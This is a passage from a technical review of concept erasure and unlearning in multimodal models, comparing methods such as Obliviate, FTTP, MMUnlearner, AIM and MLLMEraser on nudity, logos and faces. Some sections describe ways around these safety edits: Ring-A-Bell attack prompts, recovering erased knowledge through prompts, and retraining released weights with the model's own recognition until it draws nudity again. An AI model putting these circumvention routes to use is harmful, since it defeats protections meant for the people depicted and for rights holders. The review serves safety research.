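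$$z_{\text{tgt}}^{(k)} = z_{\theta^*}(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big(z_{\theta^*}(\hat{x}_{<k}, c) - z_{\theta^*}(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing)\big)$$

where $\theta^*$ marks the teacher's weights. The softmax function turns these logits into a probability for every visual token $v$:

$$p_{\text{tgt}}^{(k)}(v) \;\propto\; p_{\varnothing}^{(k)}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\varnothing}^{(k)}(v)}{p_{c}^{(k)}(v)}\right)^{\eta}$$

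The ratio shows how strongly the target penalises a token. With $\eta = 2$, the setting for Liquid, a token that the prompt makes four times as likely becomes 16 times less likely relative to a token that the prompt doesn't affect. The shared prefix already contains part of the logo, so the edited model also learns not to continue a logo that it has begun to draw.

The edited model, or student, processes the same rollout with the prompt $c$, and training moves its predictions towards the target at all positions at once:

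$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Obliviate}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{tgt}}^{(k)} \,\|\, p_{\theta}^{(k)}\big), \qquad p_{\theta}^{(k)} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(z_{\theta}(\hat{x}_{<k}, c)\big)$$

A transformer can predict every position of a known sequence in one pass, so a single Liquid image supplies 1,024 training signals. In the Coca-Cola logo experiment, updates on isolated tokens had no visible effect in the first 40 steps, whereas full rollouts removed the logo within 20 steps.

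The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ compares the two full probability distributions. A cross-entropy loss would treat only one token as correct at each position, even where many tokens would look equally good. On Liquid, cross-entropy erased nudity almost as well as the KL loss, but it raised the FID from 14.24 to 23.24, while the KL loss raised it to 15.41.

The formulas also suggest why Obliviate can train on the whole image without EAR's masking. Where the teacher's predictions are the same with and without the prompt, as they might be for a patch of sky, the bracket in the target is zero. The student starts as a copy of the teacher, so its loss there also starts at zero, and that region doesn't push the student to change. This protects the background in the rollout, but it doesn't protect every other ability of the model, because the loss has no separate retain term.

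### How well the images lost the concept

On Liquid, Obliviate reduced the share of images containing nudity from 91.58% to 3.15% on Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to recover erased concepts through indirect or optimised wording. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the model to draw a harmless picture when the prompt contained the concept, left nudity in 45.26% of images. Adding the concept as a negative prompt at generation time, which changes no weights, left it in 35.79%.

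Janus-Pro allows a direct comparison with EAR. The figures are the shares of images in which a detector found the concept.

| Concept and test, on Janus-Pro | Before | EAR | Obliviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 55.79% | 11.58% | 1.05% |
| Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 62.08% | 28.33% | 18.11% |
| Coca-Cola logo | 87.77% | 85.61% | 0.18% |
| Gore, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 94.74% | 88.06% | 77.83% |

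For nudity, the FID rose from 12.39 to 31.63 with EAR but was 12.31 with Obliviate. EAR's almost complete failure on the Coca-Cola logo may be weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because Shakibania and colleagues used the published EAR model for nudity but trained their own versions for the logo and gore, and EAR's results depend on choosing a suitable window length for each concept. Even so, their loss removed the logo from all three models they tested. When they replaced their three judges with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it detected the logo in 1.08% of images from the edited Janus-Pro, compared with 64.03% before the edit.

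The method has limits on gore, where the detection rate stayed at 39.06% on Liquid, 56.78% on Emu3-Gen and 77.83% on Janus-Pro. Blood and horror vary in appearance, and a rollout from a short prompt may cover only a small part of the category. The detector, Q16, also flags other kinds of inappropriate images, so some of the remaining detections may not be gore.

Erasing several concepts together was also harder. Shakibania and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to erase individual object classes, such as parachutes and tench (a fish), from Janus-Pro, then merged them. The average detection rate was zero for one or two classes, but rose to 12.20% for three, 25.05% for four and 47.56% for five. Training separate adapters for text and images would double the number of adapters per concept, and merging them could cause similar interference.

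The prompts in these tests also leave gaps. The 56 Coca-Cola prompts from the original benchmark all contain the brand name, and so do the ten published examples of the 500 prompts that Shakibania and colleagues added. The low logo scores therefore may not hold for requests that only describe the can. Ring-A-Bell avoids plain wording, but its creators designed it for diffusion models. Fan and colleagues found that Janus-Pro often responds to such unusual prompts with the same picture, a blue sky above a dark silhouette, both before and after erasure, so a low score on them can mean that the model didn't understand them. Shakibania and colleagues leave attacks designed against their edited models to future work.

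Other methods target models that predict an image scale by scale, from coarse to fine. In *Closing the Safety Gap*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that applying diffusion methods directly to these models causes errors that build up from one scale to the next. Their framework, VARE, gives the original and edited models the same tokens from a harmless image as context, much as Obliviate gives both predictions the same rollout. Their full method, S-VARE, also skips tokens that are already close to the target. On the image generator Infinity-2B, it reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks from 75.9% to 7.4%. In *SACE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt has most of its influence at the first and coarsest scale, and they edit only that scale. On Infinity-8B, the share of images that people judged to contain nudity fell from 97.7% to 17.5%, but churches still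 appeared in 65% of images for church prompts. In their reproduction, S-VARE left nudity at 80.9%, so it is uncertain how well S-VARE works on the larger model.

### The untested text side

These results support a separate loss for images, but they don't show what happens to the concept in text. *EAR* tests only images, and VARE and SACE work on a generator that writes no text. The only text test in the Obliviate experiments is POPE, a general benchmark of whether a model can recognise objects in pictures. Janus-Pro scored 87.83 before erasure and stayed near 87.5 after one to five object classes were erased.

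The stable POPE score shows that the edit did little harm to Janus-Pro's general ability to understand pictures. But POPE's questions don't target the erased classes, so the edited model could keep or lose the word "tench" with almost no effect on the score. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test whether an edited model can name or describe an erased concept.

The design of the edit doesn't show whether the model will forget the word in its text output either. On Janus-Pro, Shakibania and colleagues left the text output layer and the encoder for uploaded photographs unchanged but added adapters to the shared backbone. They trained the model neither to forget the word nor to retain it. Supporters of separate erasure would say the text therefore needs its own objective.

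### One recipe for text and images

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Token and Pixel*, came closer to a matched pair of objectives. They set out to fix a problem with gradient ascent, which makes everything in a training example less likely, including the parts unrelated to the concept. When they used gradient ascent to make a vision-language model forget Donald Trump, the model answered questions about his picture by repeating the word "The".

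Their method, FTTP, applies gradient ascent only to the part of an example that shows the concept and ordinary training to the rest. For a sentence about an image $I$, let $C$ be the positions of the words that name the concept, such as "Donald" and "Trump". Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = \sum_{s \in C} \log p_{\theta}(w_s \mid I, w_{<s}) \;-\; \sum_{s \notin C} \log p_{\theta}(w_s \mid I, w_{<s})$$

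which makes the name less likely and the other words in the sentence more likely. For a diffusion model, a segmentation tool marks the pixels that show the concept, and this gives a mask $M$ with ones inside the marked region and zeros outside. The loss then has the same form, but with errors in the predicted noise $\epsilon$ in place of word probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\left\| M \odot (\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}) \right\|_2^2 \;+\; \left\| (1 - M) \odot (\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}) \right\|_2^2$$

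Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the image, $\epsilon_{\theta}$ is the model's prediction of it, and $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The surrounding words and pixels serve as the retain set, so the method needs no extra examples of what to keep.

On the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA, FTTP scored 95.3 for forgetting Donald Trump in new pictures, compared with 36.3 for plain gradient ascent. The score for unrelated knowledge was 27.4 with FTTP and 0.3 with gradient ascent. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, FTTP removed all four tested concepts from every image the classifier checked. It needed about 20 training steps per concept, compared with 1,000 for ESD, although ESD preserved image quality better for three of the four.

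The recipe needed one adjustment for images that it didn't need for text. The basic version removed a concept's colour and texture, but the model still drew its outline. Li and colleagues suspect that ordinary training just outside the mask preserved the boundary, and they solved the problem by enlarging the mask. They also say the image version may not work for a painter's style, because a style covers the whole picture and leaves no region to keep. Obliviate, which needs no mask, reduced Van Gogh's style in all three of its test models. So even closely matched objectives for text and images may have to differ in practice.

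The text version has a different weakness. The model sometimes gives a false answer instead of saying it doesn't know, as when the edited LLaVA identified a picture of Donald Trump as "President Obama". The benchmark counts this as forgetting, but a company responding to a privacy request might not want its model to attach the wrong name to someone's face.

Li and colleagues erased Elon Musk and Hello Kitty from both LLaVA and Stable Diffusion, which share no weights. Erasing Musk from LLaVA's text therefore couldn't help or hinder erasing him from Stable Diffusion's images. Their experiments show that the same idea works for both outputs, but not that a unified model can learn from both losses at once.

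### Combining the losses

In a unified model, the most direct way to combine separate objectives is a weighted sum with one forget loss for each route and a retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{p} w_p\, F_p(\theta; D_p) + \lambda\, R(\theta; D_r)$$

The index $p$ runs over the four routes. For each route, $F_p$ is the forget loss, $D_p$ is the set of training examples, and $w_p$ is the weight. For the retain loss $R$, $D_r$ must now include both ordinary text and ordinary images.

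The choice of $F_p$ depends on the model. For Liquid, it could be NPO on the routes that end in text and the Obliviate loss on those that end in images. The same pair would suit Janus-Pro, with each loss applied to its own output layer. BLIP3-o would need an image loss like ESD's.

Choosing the weights is difficult. With gradient ascent on text, the model can keep reducing the total loss by making "Coca-Cola" less likely in text while it still draws the logo. NPO and the KL loss are safer because both level off. The losses are also on different scales, since Obliviate averages over more than a thousand visual tokens, while a text answer may contain only two tokens that matter.

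A sum also doesn't match the definition of joint absence, which depends on the route with the highest residual rate. Reducing the text rate from 2% to 1% might lower the total as much as reducing the image rate from 30% to 20%, but only the second change brings the model much closer to passing. One remedy would be to measure the residual rates during training and give more weight to the worst route, but this would require generating and checking images throughout, which takes far more computation than checking short answers.

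### When the gradients conflict

Text and image losses can also work against each other in shared weights. Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the text loss and $g_I$ the gradient of the image loss, both with respect to the same weights. With equal weighting, a small training step of size $\alpha$ moves the weights by $-\alpha\,(g_T + g_I)$, and the text loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_T \approx -\alpha\left(\|g_T\|^2 + g_T \cdot g_I\right)$$

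If the gradients point in similar directions, the product $g_T \cdot g_I$ is positive, and the image loss helps the model forget the concept in text. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative. Suppose $\|g_T\| = 1$, $\|g_I\| = 3$, and the cosine of the angle between the gradients is $-0.5$. The bracket then equals $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the text loss goes up even though it is part of the sum. The model becomes more likely to write about the concept as it learns not to draw it.

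Wei, Munir and Marculescu (2025), in *Mitigating Intra- and Inter-modal Forgetting in Continual Learning of Unified Multimodal Models*, found this kind of interference when they trained a unified model on a series of tasks that involve answering questions about pictures. The training reduced accuracy on earlier question sets such as ScienceQA, which is the familiar problem of new training overwriting what a model learned before. It also reduced the quality of the images the model generated, even though it didn't target image generation. They attribute the loss of image quality to conflict between the gradients for text and images.

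Modality-Decoupled Experts (MoDE) gives text and images separate small adapters. If the text loss changes only the text adapter and the image loss changes only the image adapter, the two gradients no longer update the same weights in conflicting ways. MoDE also uses knowledge distillation, which preserves the model's existing abilities by training it to stay close to its original outputs. MoDE reduced both kinds of forgetting more than earlier methods did.

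The separation may not need to extend through the whole network. *Uni-X* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that text and image gradients conflict most in the earliest and last layers of a shared transformer, and less in the middle layers, where the model represents more abstract meaning. For erasure, this could favour separate adapters near the input and output, with a shared edit between them. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) instead separates parts of the feed-forward layers, which process each token individually, and keeps the attention layers shared so that the two tasks can still exchange useful information.

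All this evidence comes from teaching models new skills, and forgetting could behave differently. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) covers a wider range of designs, from fully shared transformers to models with separate components for each modality. It also changes both abilities, teaching the models to generate personalised images as well as to answer questions. Interference between text and images decreased as the designs kept more of their weights separate. But drawing someone's dog and answering science questions are unrelated tasks, whereas erasing a logo from both images and text involves a single concept. The gradients for the two erasures might therefore point in similar directions much more often. If so, one joint edit would work well, and the case for separate adapters would be weaker. Researchers could check this in Liquid by measuring the angle between the image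 and text forget gradients for the same concept.

There are also ways to reduce conflict without separate adapters. Gradient surgery removes the part of one gradient that opposes the other. When $g_T \cdot g_I$ is negative, the image gradient becomes

$$g_I' = g_I - \frac{g_I \cdot g_T}{\|g_T\|^2}\, g_T$$

which is at right angles to $g_T$, so to a first approximation the image step no longer affects the text loss. *Rosetta* (2026) uses a related projection when it trains unified models and warns that strict separation cuts off useful exchange between modalities. For erasure, less exchange means less interference, but it also means that forgetting in text is less likely to spread to images. Each route then depends more heavily on its own training examples, and any gap in them is more likely to remain.

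Separate adapters also don't guarantee that an edit to one output leaves the other unchanged. If the model chooses an adapter by token type, a request for a picture still passes through the text adapter, because the request consists of words. A text edit could therefore change the images, for better or worse.

Separate erasure has a more serious drawback for models with public weights. A developer can merge a single LoRA adapter into the backbone before release, so that no removable part remains. Adapters that apply only to text or only to images can't be merged into shared layers, because each would then affect both outputs. The developer would have to release them as separate parts, alongside a backbone that still contains the concept. Anyone with the weights could then remove the adapters, just as they can remove Stable Diffusion's output filter.

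## The case for removing a concept from some outputs only

People who doubt that a concept should be removed from the whole model would first ask which outputs do harm, then remove the concept from those and protect it in the rest. If a complaint is about fake image advertisements for a company, for example, deleting the company from the model's text as well takes more work and risks more damage than the complaint calls for.

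This changes what counts as success. Let $E$ be the set of routes that the concept should disappear from, and $K$ the set of routes where it should stay. A selective edit succeeds if

$$r_p \le \tau_p \ \text{ for every } p \in E, \qquad r_p \ge \kappa_p \ \text{ for every } p \in K$$

As before, $r_p$ is the residual rate on route $p$. The limit $\tau_p$ is the highest acceptable rate on an erased route, and $\kappa_p$ is the lowest acceptable rate on a kept one, normally close to the rate before the edit. Joint absence is the special case in which $E$ contains all four routes. An edit that removes the concept everywhere passes a test of joint absence but fails this test if $K$ contains any route.

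### How the purpose sets the scope

Every route can harm a private person. The model could write her address, draw her in a scene that never happened, name her from a photograph taken in the street, or edit an uploaded photograph to place her in a new setting. $K$ is empty, so the purpose itself requires joint absence.

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a deletion request might have nothing to do with what a model outputs. A model could pass every test on all four routes even though the person's data helped to shape its weights. How far Article 17 applies to trained models is still an open legal question.

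For a trademark, the harm comes mostly from drawing the logo, so $E$ contains text-to-image and image-to-image. The two routes that end in text belong in $K$, because a model with Coca-Cola erased from its text outputs couldn't answer a question about the company's history or tell a blind user which can is on the shelf in a photograph.

Nudity has the same $E$ and $K$, but for a different reason. A model has to recognize nudity to check pictures for it, including its own, before anyone sees them. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about Spiderman. An output filter has to identify Spiderman to block him, so its developers probably have to train it on data that contain him. Removing him from the generative model would therefore not remove him from the whole system.

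This is a good reason to keep the knowledge somewhere, but not necessarily in the model that generates images. A separate classifier could do the filtering, and developers could then erase nudity from all of the unified model's outputs. The argument for keeping recognition inside the model is strongest when the developer wants it to check its own images or users need it to moderate other people's.

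### Forgetting a face but keeping the facts

Several methods for vision-language models are designed to stop the model from recognizing a person in a picture while preserving its ability to answer text questions about that person. This means erasing the image-to-text route and keeping the text-to-text route.

*MMUnlearner* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) sets out this goal as three requirements. The model should fail questions that depend on recognizing the target in a picture, still answer other questions about pictures, and still answer text-only questions about the target.

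Their method performs gradient ascent on picture questions about the target, but only on selected weights. To choose them, it compares two sets of examples. The target set $T$ contains the picture questions to forget. The preserved set $P$ contains text questions about the same people, along with picture and text questions about others. Weight $i$ takes part in the forgetting if

$$\frac{\left(\partial \mathcal{L}_T / \partial \theta_i\right)^2}{\left(\partial \mathcal{L}_P / \partial \theta_i\right)^2} \ge 1$$

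The squared gradient of a loss approximates how much a weight matters to the examples used to compute that loss. The rule therefore leaves a weight out of the forgetting step if it matters more to the preserved knowledge than to the target. A separate loss on retained questions about pictures can still change that weight.

The main test was MLLMU-Bench, a set of invented personal profiles, each with a portrait, seven multiple-choice questions about the picture and seven in text only. The researchers first fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the profiles to teach it the information they would later remove. After unlearning, its accuracy on picture questions about the people to be forgotten fell from 45.8% to 31.2%, while the best of the older methods lowered it only to 40.0%. Accuracy on text questions about the same people fell from 38.4% to 34.2%, and on picture questions about other people from 45.2%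 to 44.2%.

These scores leave little room to measure forgetting, because the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly to begin with, and guessing would score 25% if each question has four options. The text scores also look noisy. In a run that updated only the vision encoder, accuracy on text questions about the targets fell from 38.4% to 33.0%, even though a question without a picture shouldn't use that encoder. That drop is larger than any difference between the methods on this measure, where they scored between 32.5% and 34.2%. The method's advantage in keeping text knowledge is clearer on another benchmark, CLEAR, where its score for overlap with the correct text answer fell from 0.367 to 0.348, while the score for plain gradient ascent fell to 0.153.

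Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, protect text outputs by freezing the language model. They train only the vision encoder and the projector that passes its output to the language model. They reason that the visual part identifies who is in the picture and the language model then retrieves the facts, so breaking the identification is enough to prevent that retrieval.

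Their forgetting loss acts on the visual features directly. For a picture of the target, let $u$ be the feature vector from the edited model and $r$ the one from the original, both scaled to length one. Let $Q$ be a queue of the original model's feature vectors from earlier training steps, and let $t$ be a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to similarity. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{k \in Q} e^{\,u \cdot k / t}}{e^{\,u \cdot r / t} + \sum_{k \in Q} e^{\,u \cdot k / t}}$$

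The loss falls as $u$ becomes less similar to $r$ relative to the vectors in the queue. Used alone, this loss pushed the target's features away without specifying where they should move, and accuracy on pictures of other people fell from 45.2% to 31.5%. Another term therefore pulls $u$ towards the average feature vector of people the model should still know. The full loss also keeps those people's features close to their original values and trains the model to answer questions about them correctly.

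A constraint on the weights gives further protection. The method records the activations $x$ that retained pictures produce at each layer and finds the directions in which they vary least, which approximate their null space. It then adds a LoRA adapter with two matrices, $A$ and $B$, to the layer's weights $W$:

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

The rows of $A$ are the low-variation directions, and $A$ stays frozen while $B$ trains. For a retained picture, $Ax$ is close to zero, so the adapter adds almost nothing to the output whatever values $B$ learns. A picture of the target can still have a component in those directions, and the adapter acts on that component.

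UMU-Bench is the clearest test because LLaVA-1.5 had learned its contents better. Accuracy on pictures of the people to be forgotten fell from 76.0% to 44.2%, while accuracy on text questions about them stayed at 82.0%. Accuracy on pictures of other people fell only from 76.3% to 74.4%. MMUnlearner lowered accuracy on pictures of the people to be forgotten almost as much, to 46.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on the text questions to 52.2% and on pictures of other people to 54.4%.

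The results were more mixed on Qwen2-VL, where accuracy on questions about pictures of real people and things fell from 48.0% to 36.1%. Wang and colleagues' comparison with MMUnlearner on that model also needs some care, because they give MMUnlearner 47.4% for pictures of other people on MLLMU-Bench, while Huo and colleagues had reported 56.0%, the same as Wang and colleagues' own result.

Both methods need pictures of the people the model should still recognize. A company may no longer have those pictures when a deletion request arrives. *AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for that situation.

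The analysis began with the internal vectors that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL compute just before answering. Vectors for questions about identity, such as someone's job, clustered by person, while those for questions about what is visible, such as the colour of a shirt, clustered by type of question, regardless of who was in the picture. This separation came from fine-tuning on the profiles and was not there in the original pretrained model.

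The researchers then trained a visual prompt, a fixed pattern of pixel changes added to a picture, to make the model answer four identity questions with "I don't know". On 11 other identity questions, LLaVA refused every time and Qwen3-VL refused 85% of the time. When asked about what was visible, LLaVA refused only 10% of questions and Qwen3-VL refused none, although LLaVA's answers kept their original meaning only 63.3% of the time.

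AIM turns this into a permanent edit. It learns one visual prompt $V_{\text{p}}$ for all pictures of the people to be forgotten, then trains the vision encoder $f_\theta$ so that an ordinary picture $v$ produces the features that the prompted picture produced before:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left\| f_{\theta}(v) - f_{\theta_0}(v + V_{\text{p}}) \right\|^2$$

where $\theta_0$ marks the encoder's original weights. To protect other people without having their pictures, AIM uses a matrix that records how sensitive the features are to each change in the weights. The developer computes it once, after the original fine-tuning, for everyone in the data. When a request arrives, AIM subtracts the part that belongs to the people being deleted. What remains describes everyone else, and the method takes smaller steps in the directions that would disturb them.

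On ReMem, a benchmark that checks that the model learned the profiles before unlearning, AIM reduced LLaVA's rate of correct answers about the people to be forgotten from 93.3% to 30.0%. On new pictures and reworded questions, the rate fell from 92.9% to 45.2%. Correct answers about other people also fell, from 100% to 76.7%. MMUnlearner, which had pictures of the people to be forgotten to train on, did better in the same test, with 23.3% correct answers about those people and 96.1% about others. But when the share of people to forget doubled to 10%, MMUnlearner's rate of correct answers about other people fell to 22.1%, compared with 78.8% for AIM.

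AIM's main strength is preserving a model's ability to describe pictures of the forgotten people. After each edit, Lee and colleagues asked the model what was visible in these pictures, and a language model judged whether the answers meant the same as before the edit. They did in 82.7% of cases with AIM and 33.3% with MMUnlearner.

The table compares the published results for LLaVA-1.5 on MLLMU-Bench. The starting scores differ because Lee and colleagues trained their own version of the model.

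| Method from | Parts it can change | Pictures of people to forget | Text questions about them | Pictures of other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | All, through a mask | 45.8% → 31.2% | 38.4% → 34.2% | 45.2% → 44.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Vision encoder and projector | 45.8% → 29.6% | 38.4% → 38.4% | 45.2% → 45.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | Vision encoder | 39.2% → 35.2% | Unchanged by design | 39.0% → 38.1% |

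All three groups give privacy as a reason for their work, but removing only visual recognition looks like the wrong scope for that purpose. Wang and colleagues use a person's home address as their example of textual knowledge to preserve. Huo and colleagues illustrate success with a model that no longer recognizes a woman's job from her portrait but still gives her year of birth when asked by name. That might suit a politician, whose career is public but who may not want strangers to identify her family's photographs. A private person would probably want the address removed first. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest combining AIM with a method that unlearns text.

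### Selective edits in a unified model

A unified model's design affects how easily a developer can remove a concept from only some of its outputs. An edit to Janus-Pro's photograph encoder alone can't change what the model writes or draws from a text prompt. After such an edit, the model might no longer recognize a particular woman in a photograph, but it could still draw her when prompted with her name. Liquid uses the same visual tokens to read and draw pictures, so it has no obvious place for this kind of edit.

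The trademark case is the opposite, because the model should stop drawing the logo but still recognize it. This is easy in principle with BLIP3-o, because the developer can edit the diffusion part alone. In Liquid, the developer would have to edit shared layers and add a retain loss with examples that name and describe the logo. The vision-language experiments can't show how well that would work, since their models don't generate images.

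### Control at run time

A developer can also intervene while the model runs, without changing its weights. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations at one or more layers, which moves the model towards a certain kind of response. *MLLMEraser* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make a vision-language model decline questions about chosen people.

The vector comes from the model's existing refusal behavior. The researchers collect activations from harmful prompts that the model refuses, each paired with an ordinary picture. They also collect activations from jailbreak prompts that it answers, each paired with a picture whose pixels they have altered to encourage a harmful answer. Subtracting the second group's average from the first's gives the direction $d$, which points from answering to refusing and contains nothing about the people to be forgotten.

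That information sits in the rule for when to apply the vector. At each layer, the activation $h$ becomes

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda\, W P h$$

The matrix $P$ removes everything in $h$ that resembles activations from the retain set, so for those questions $Ph$ is close to zero and steering has almost no effect. The matrix $W$ maps what is left of the forget set's activations onto $d$. Both matrices are calculated directly rather than trained, and $\lambda$ sets the steering strength. Steering every input without this rule cut Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on real celebrities from 78.3% to 4.1%.

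With the rule, accuracy on pictures of the people to be forgotten fell from 67.2% to 19.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 42.4% to 11.2% on LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy on the retain set fell by less than two points on each model. The method also works on text-only questions, where Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 18.6%. It was weaker on altered portraits and reworded questions, where Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on picture questions fell only from 68.8% to 38.4%.

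LLaVA's score of 11.2% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because refusals count as wrong answers. The score therefore measures how often the model refuses, and the knowledge stays in the weights. Keeping that knowledge can be an advantage for a hosted service, because the operator can switch the steering off if a deletion request turns out to be mistaken, or switch it on for only some customers. The Coca-Cola Company, for example, might want a model that draws its logo even if nobody else may use the logo.

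Steering could also depend on the route. On Liquid, an operator could limit steering to the tokens after the one that starts an image. But a refusal is text, and a direction that leads to "I can't answer that" has no clear equivalent among visual tokens. The direction for images would have to come from something else, such as the difference between cans with and without the logo. Ding and colleagues tested neither image generation nor copyright.

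### Filters, and what they can claim

Filters work outside the model. An input filter checks the user's request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the result before the user sees it. Either can be a classifier, with its own errors. The developer can also use a system prompt to add instructions to every request, though Bogen and colleagues describe this approach as generally imprecise. A negative prompt is a similar instruction for images.

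A filter can back up an edit to the weights. Suppose an edited model draws a logo in 5.22% of its images, and an output filter misses one logo in ten. If the two fail independently, about 0.5% of requests still produce the logo. But they may fail together, because a distorted or half-hidden logo is harder for both to catch. The true rate could then be as high as 5.22%.

An edit to the weights may not be fundamentally different from a filter. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the outputs. By removal they mostly mean taking examples out of the training data and training a new model, or using a method that provably approximates this. Removal in this sense applies to particular items, such as one photograph. A concept such as Spiderman is spread over countless examples, including people in Halloween costumes, and there is no obvious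 rule for deciding which of them to remove.

Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely but not necessarily impossible. It includes both filters and further training of a finished model. By this definition, ESD, NPO, Obliviate and MMUnlearner all suppress concepts, even if their names suggest otherwise.

Bogen and colleagues also argue that achieving one goal does not guarantee the other. A model can stop producing a photograph that still influences its weights, and a model that was never trained on a copyrighted image can produce something close to it by generalizing. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model that can generate images of Mickey Mouse even though its only training pictures of him came from personal photographs.

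If every practical edit only suppresses a concept, the case for a narrower scope is stronger, because editing the shared weights doesn't delete the concept either. The developer is deciding where to suppress it, and can reasonably choose only the outputs where it does harm. This argument is weaker if a law requires the removal of someone's training data, because then both broad and narrow edits may be insufficient.

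### What can go wrong with a narrower scope

The most practical objection concerns released weights. A filter or steering rule is part of the software around the model, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave it out, as they can with Stable Diffusion's filter. Edits to the vision encoder are harder to remove because they change the weights, and Wang and colleagues' adapter can be merged into the weights too. But the language model still contains all the facts, and someone with a copy of the original encoder might restore recognition by putting it back. None of these experiments tested that.

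Filters can also be inconsistent across text and images. A unified model needs one filter for the text it writes and another for the images it draws, and any input filters also have to handle both. Each filter has its own training data and misses different cases. The text filter might block "Coca-Cola" while the image filter misses the red can, the same mismatch that can result from editing the two outputs separately. A filter that judges one message at a time can also miss a chained request.

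A more serious objection is that users may be able to use knowledge kept for one type of output to get around its removal from another. If developers erase a woman's face from a model but not her address, a stranger can find her name with a reverse image search and then ask the model for the address in text. In the trademark case, a user can prompt for a picture with the model's own description of the logo. A user can even recover erased knowledge by supplying part of it in the prompt, which the model combines with the information it retains. Bogen and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this "ununlearning."

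When the erased concept is nudity, keeping the model's ability to recognize it carries a particular risk. A model that can tell whether a picture contains nudity can also score attempts to draw it. Someone with the weights could generate many images, have the model pick out the closest ones, and train it on those until it could draw nudity again. Removing recognition from the unified model wouldn't prevent this, because a separate classifier would work just as well, but the attacker would then have to find one.

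How serious these risks are depends on how much the text and image routes share. If Liquid stores what it needs to describe a logo separately from what it needs to draw one, a developer can remove the ability to draw it with little damage to the ability to describe it. If both abilities depend on the same weights, it is harder to remove one without affecting the other, and the remaining ability may gradually restore the one that was removed.

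## Do text and images draw on the same stored knowledge?

A single edit to the shared weights can remove a concept from both text and image outputs only if both depend on what the edit changes. That is plausible in Liquid, which processes text and images in the same layers. But those layers could store one association between the concept's name and a description and another between the name and a picture, so an edit could break one and leave the other intact.

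Researchers haven't settled this. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) notes that recent studies of how knowledge moves between language, image understanding and image generation often reach different conclusions. This may be partly because stored knowledge is easy to confuse with accessible knowledge. Knowledge is stored if some use of the model can bring it out of the weights, and it is accessible on a particular route, such as text output, if ordinary prompts on that route bring it out. A model that draws a logo perfectly but can't describe it has stored the logo, yet it would score the same on a text test as a model that had never encountered the logo.

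### Posters a model can draw but not describe

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) named this gap after aphasia, a condition in which people have trouble producing or understanding language. They chose nine famous film posters because training data probably contain many copies of them but few detailed descriptions. They asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce each poster from memory as an image and, in a separate conversation, to describe it in words.

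Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, compared each image and description with the real poster. It combined the details from these comparisons into one list of requirements per poster, then graded both the image and the description against that list. Aerni and colleagues repeated the grading three times and corrected the lists by hand. The descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements and the images about 6%. ChatGPT-5's description of the *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* poster had Harry holding a wand instead of a sword, and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which the poster shows.

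The grading method makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. When a description invented a character, the list gained a requirement that this character be absent, so that description was bound to fail it. In the one grading run with published counts, leaving out these requirements lowers the failures to 43 of 122 for the descriptions (35%) and 6 of 122 for the images (5%), which is still a sevenfold difference.

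OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's architecture, which is a bigger obstacle to telling whether text and images share weights. Aerni and colleagues take GPT-5's accurate editing of images over several messages as evidence of a shared representation of text and images, but they accept that it may call a separate model to draw. If it does, that model alone might store the details of the posters. They also couldn't compare GPT-5 with another system, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 and Grok 4 couldn't reproduce the posters at all.

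### Faces learned in the backbone alone

Aerni and colleagues trained two open models themselves, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to control where the knowledge went. Harmon has 1.5 billion weights and fills in an image's internal representation over several passes instead of predicting discrete tokens.

The training data were 600 synthetic portraits, one for each combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessory options. Each portrait had a random name, and the models learned to draw the portrait from its name. A vision-language model then checked the four attributes in the new drawings. For the text test, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the same people, such as which hair colour a named person has. Guessing would score about 20%.

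Both models drew the attributes accurately, but their text answers were right only about a third as often, barely above guessing. The exception was Harmon's score on accessories, which may be too high because the scoring discarded nonsensical answers, including some of Harmon's. Poor general language ability doesn't explain the whole failure, because Harmon scored well above chance when the question included a description of the face, with the attributes in German to prevent simple copying.

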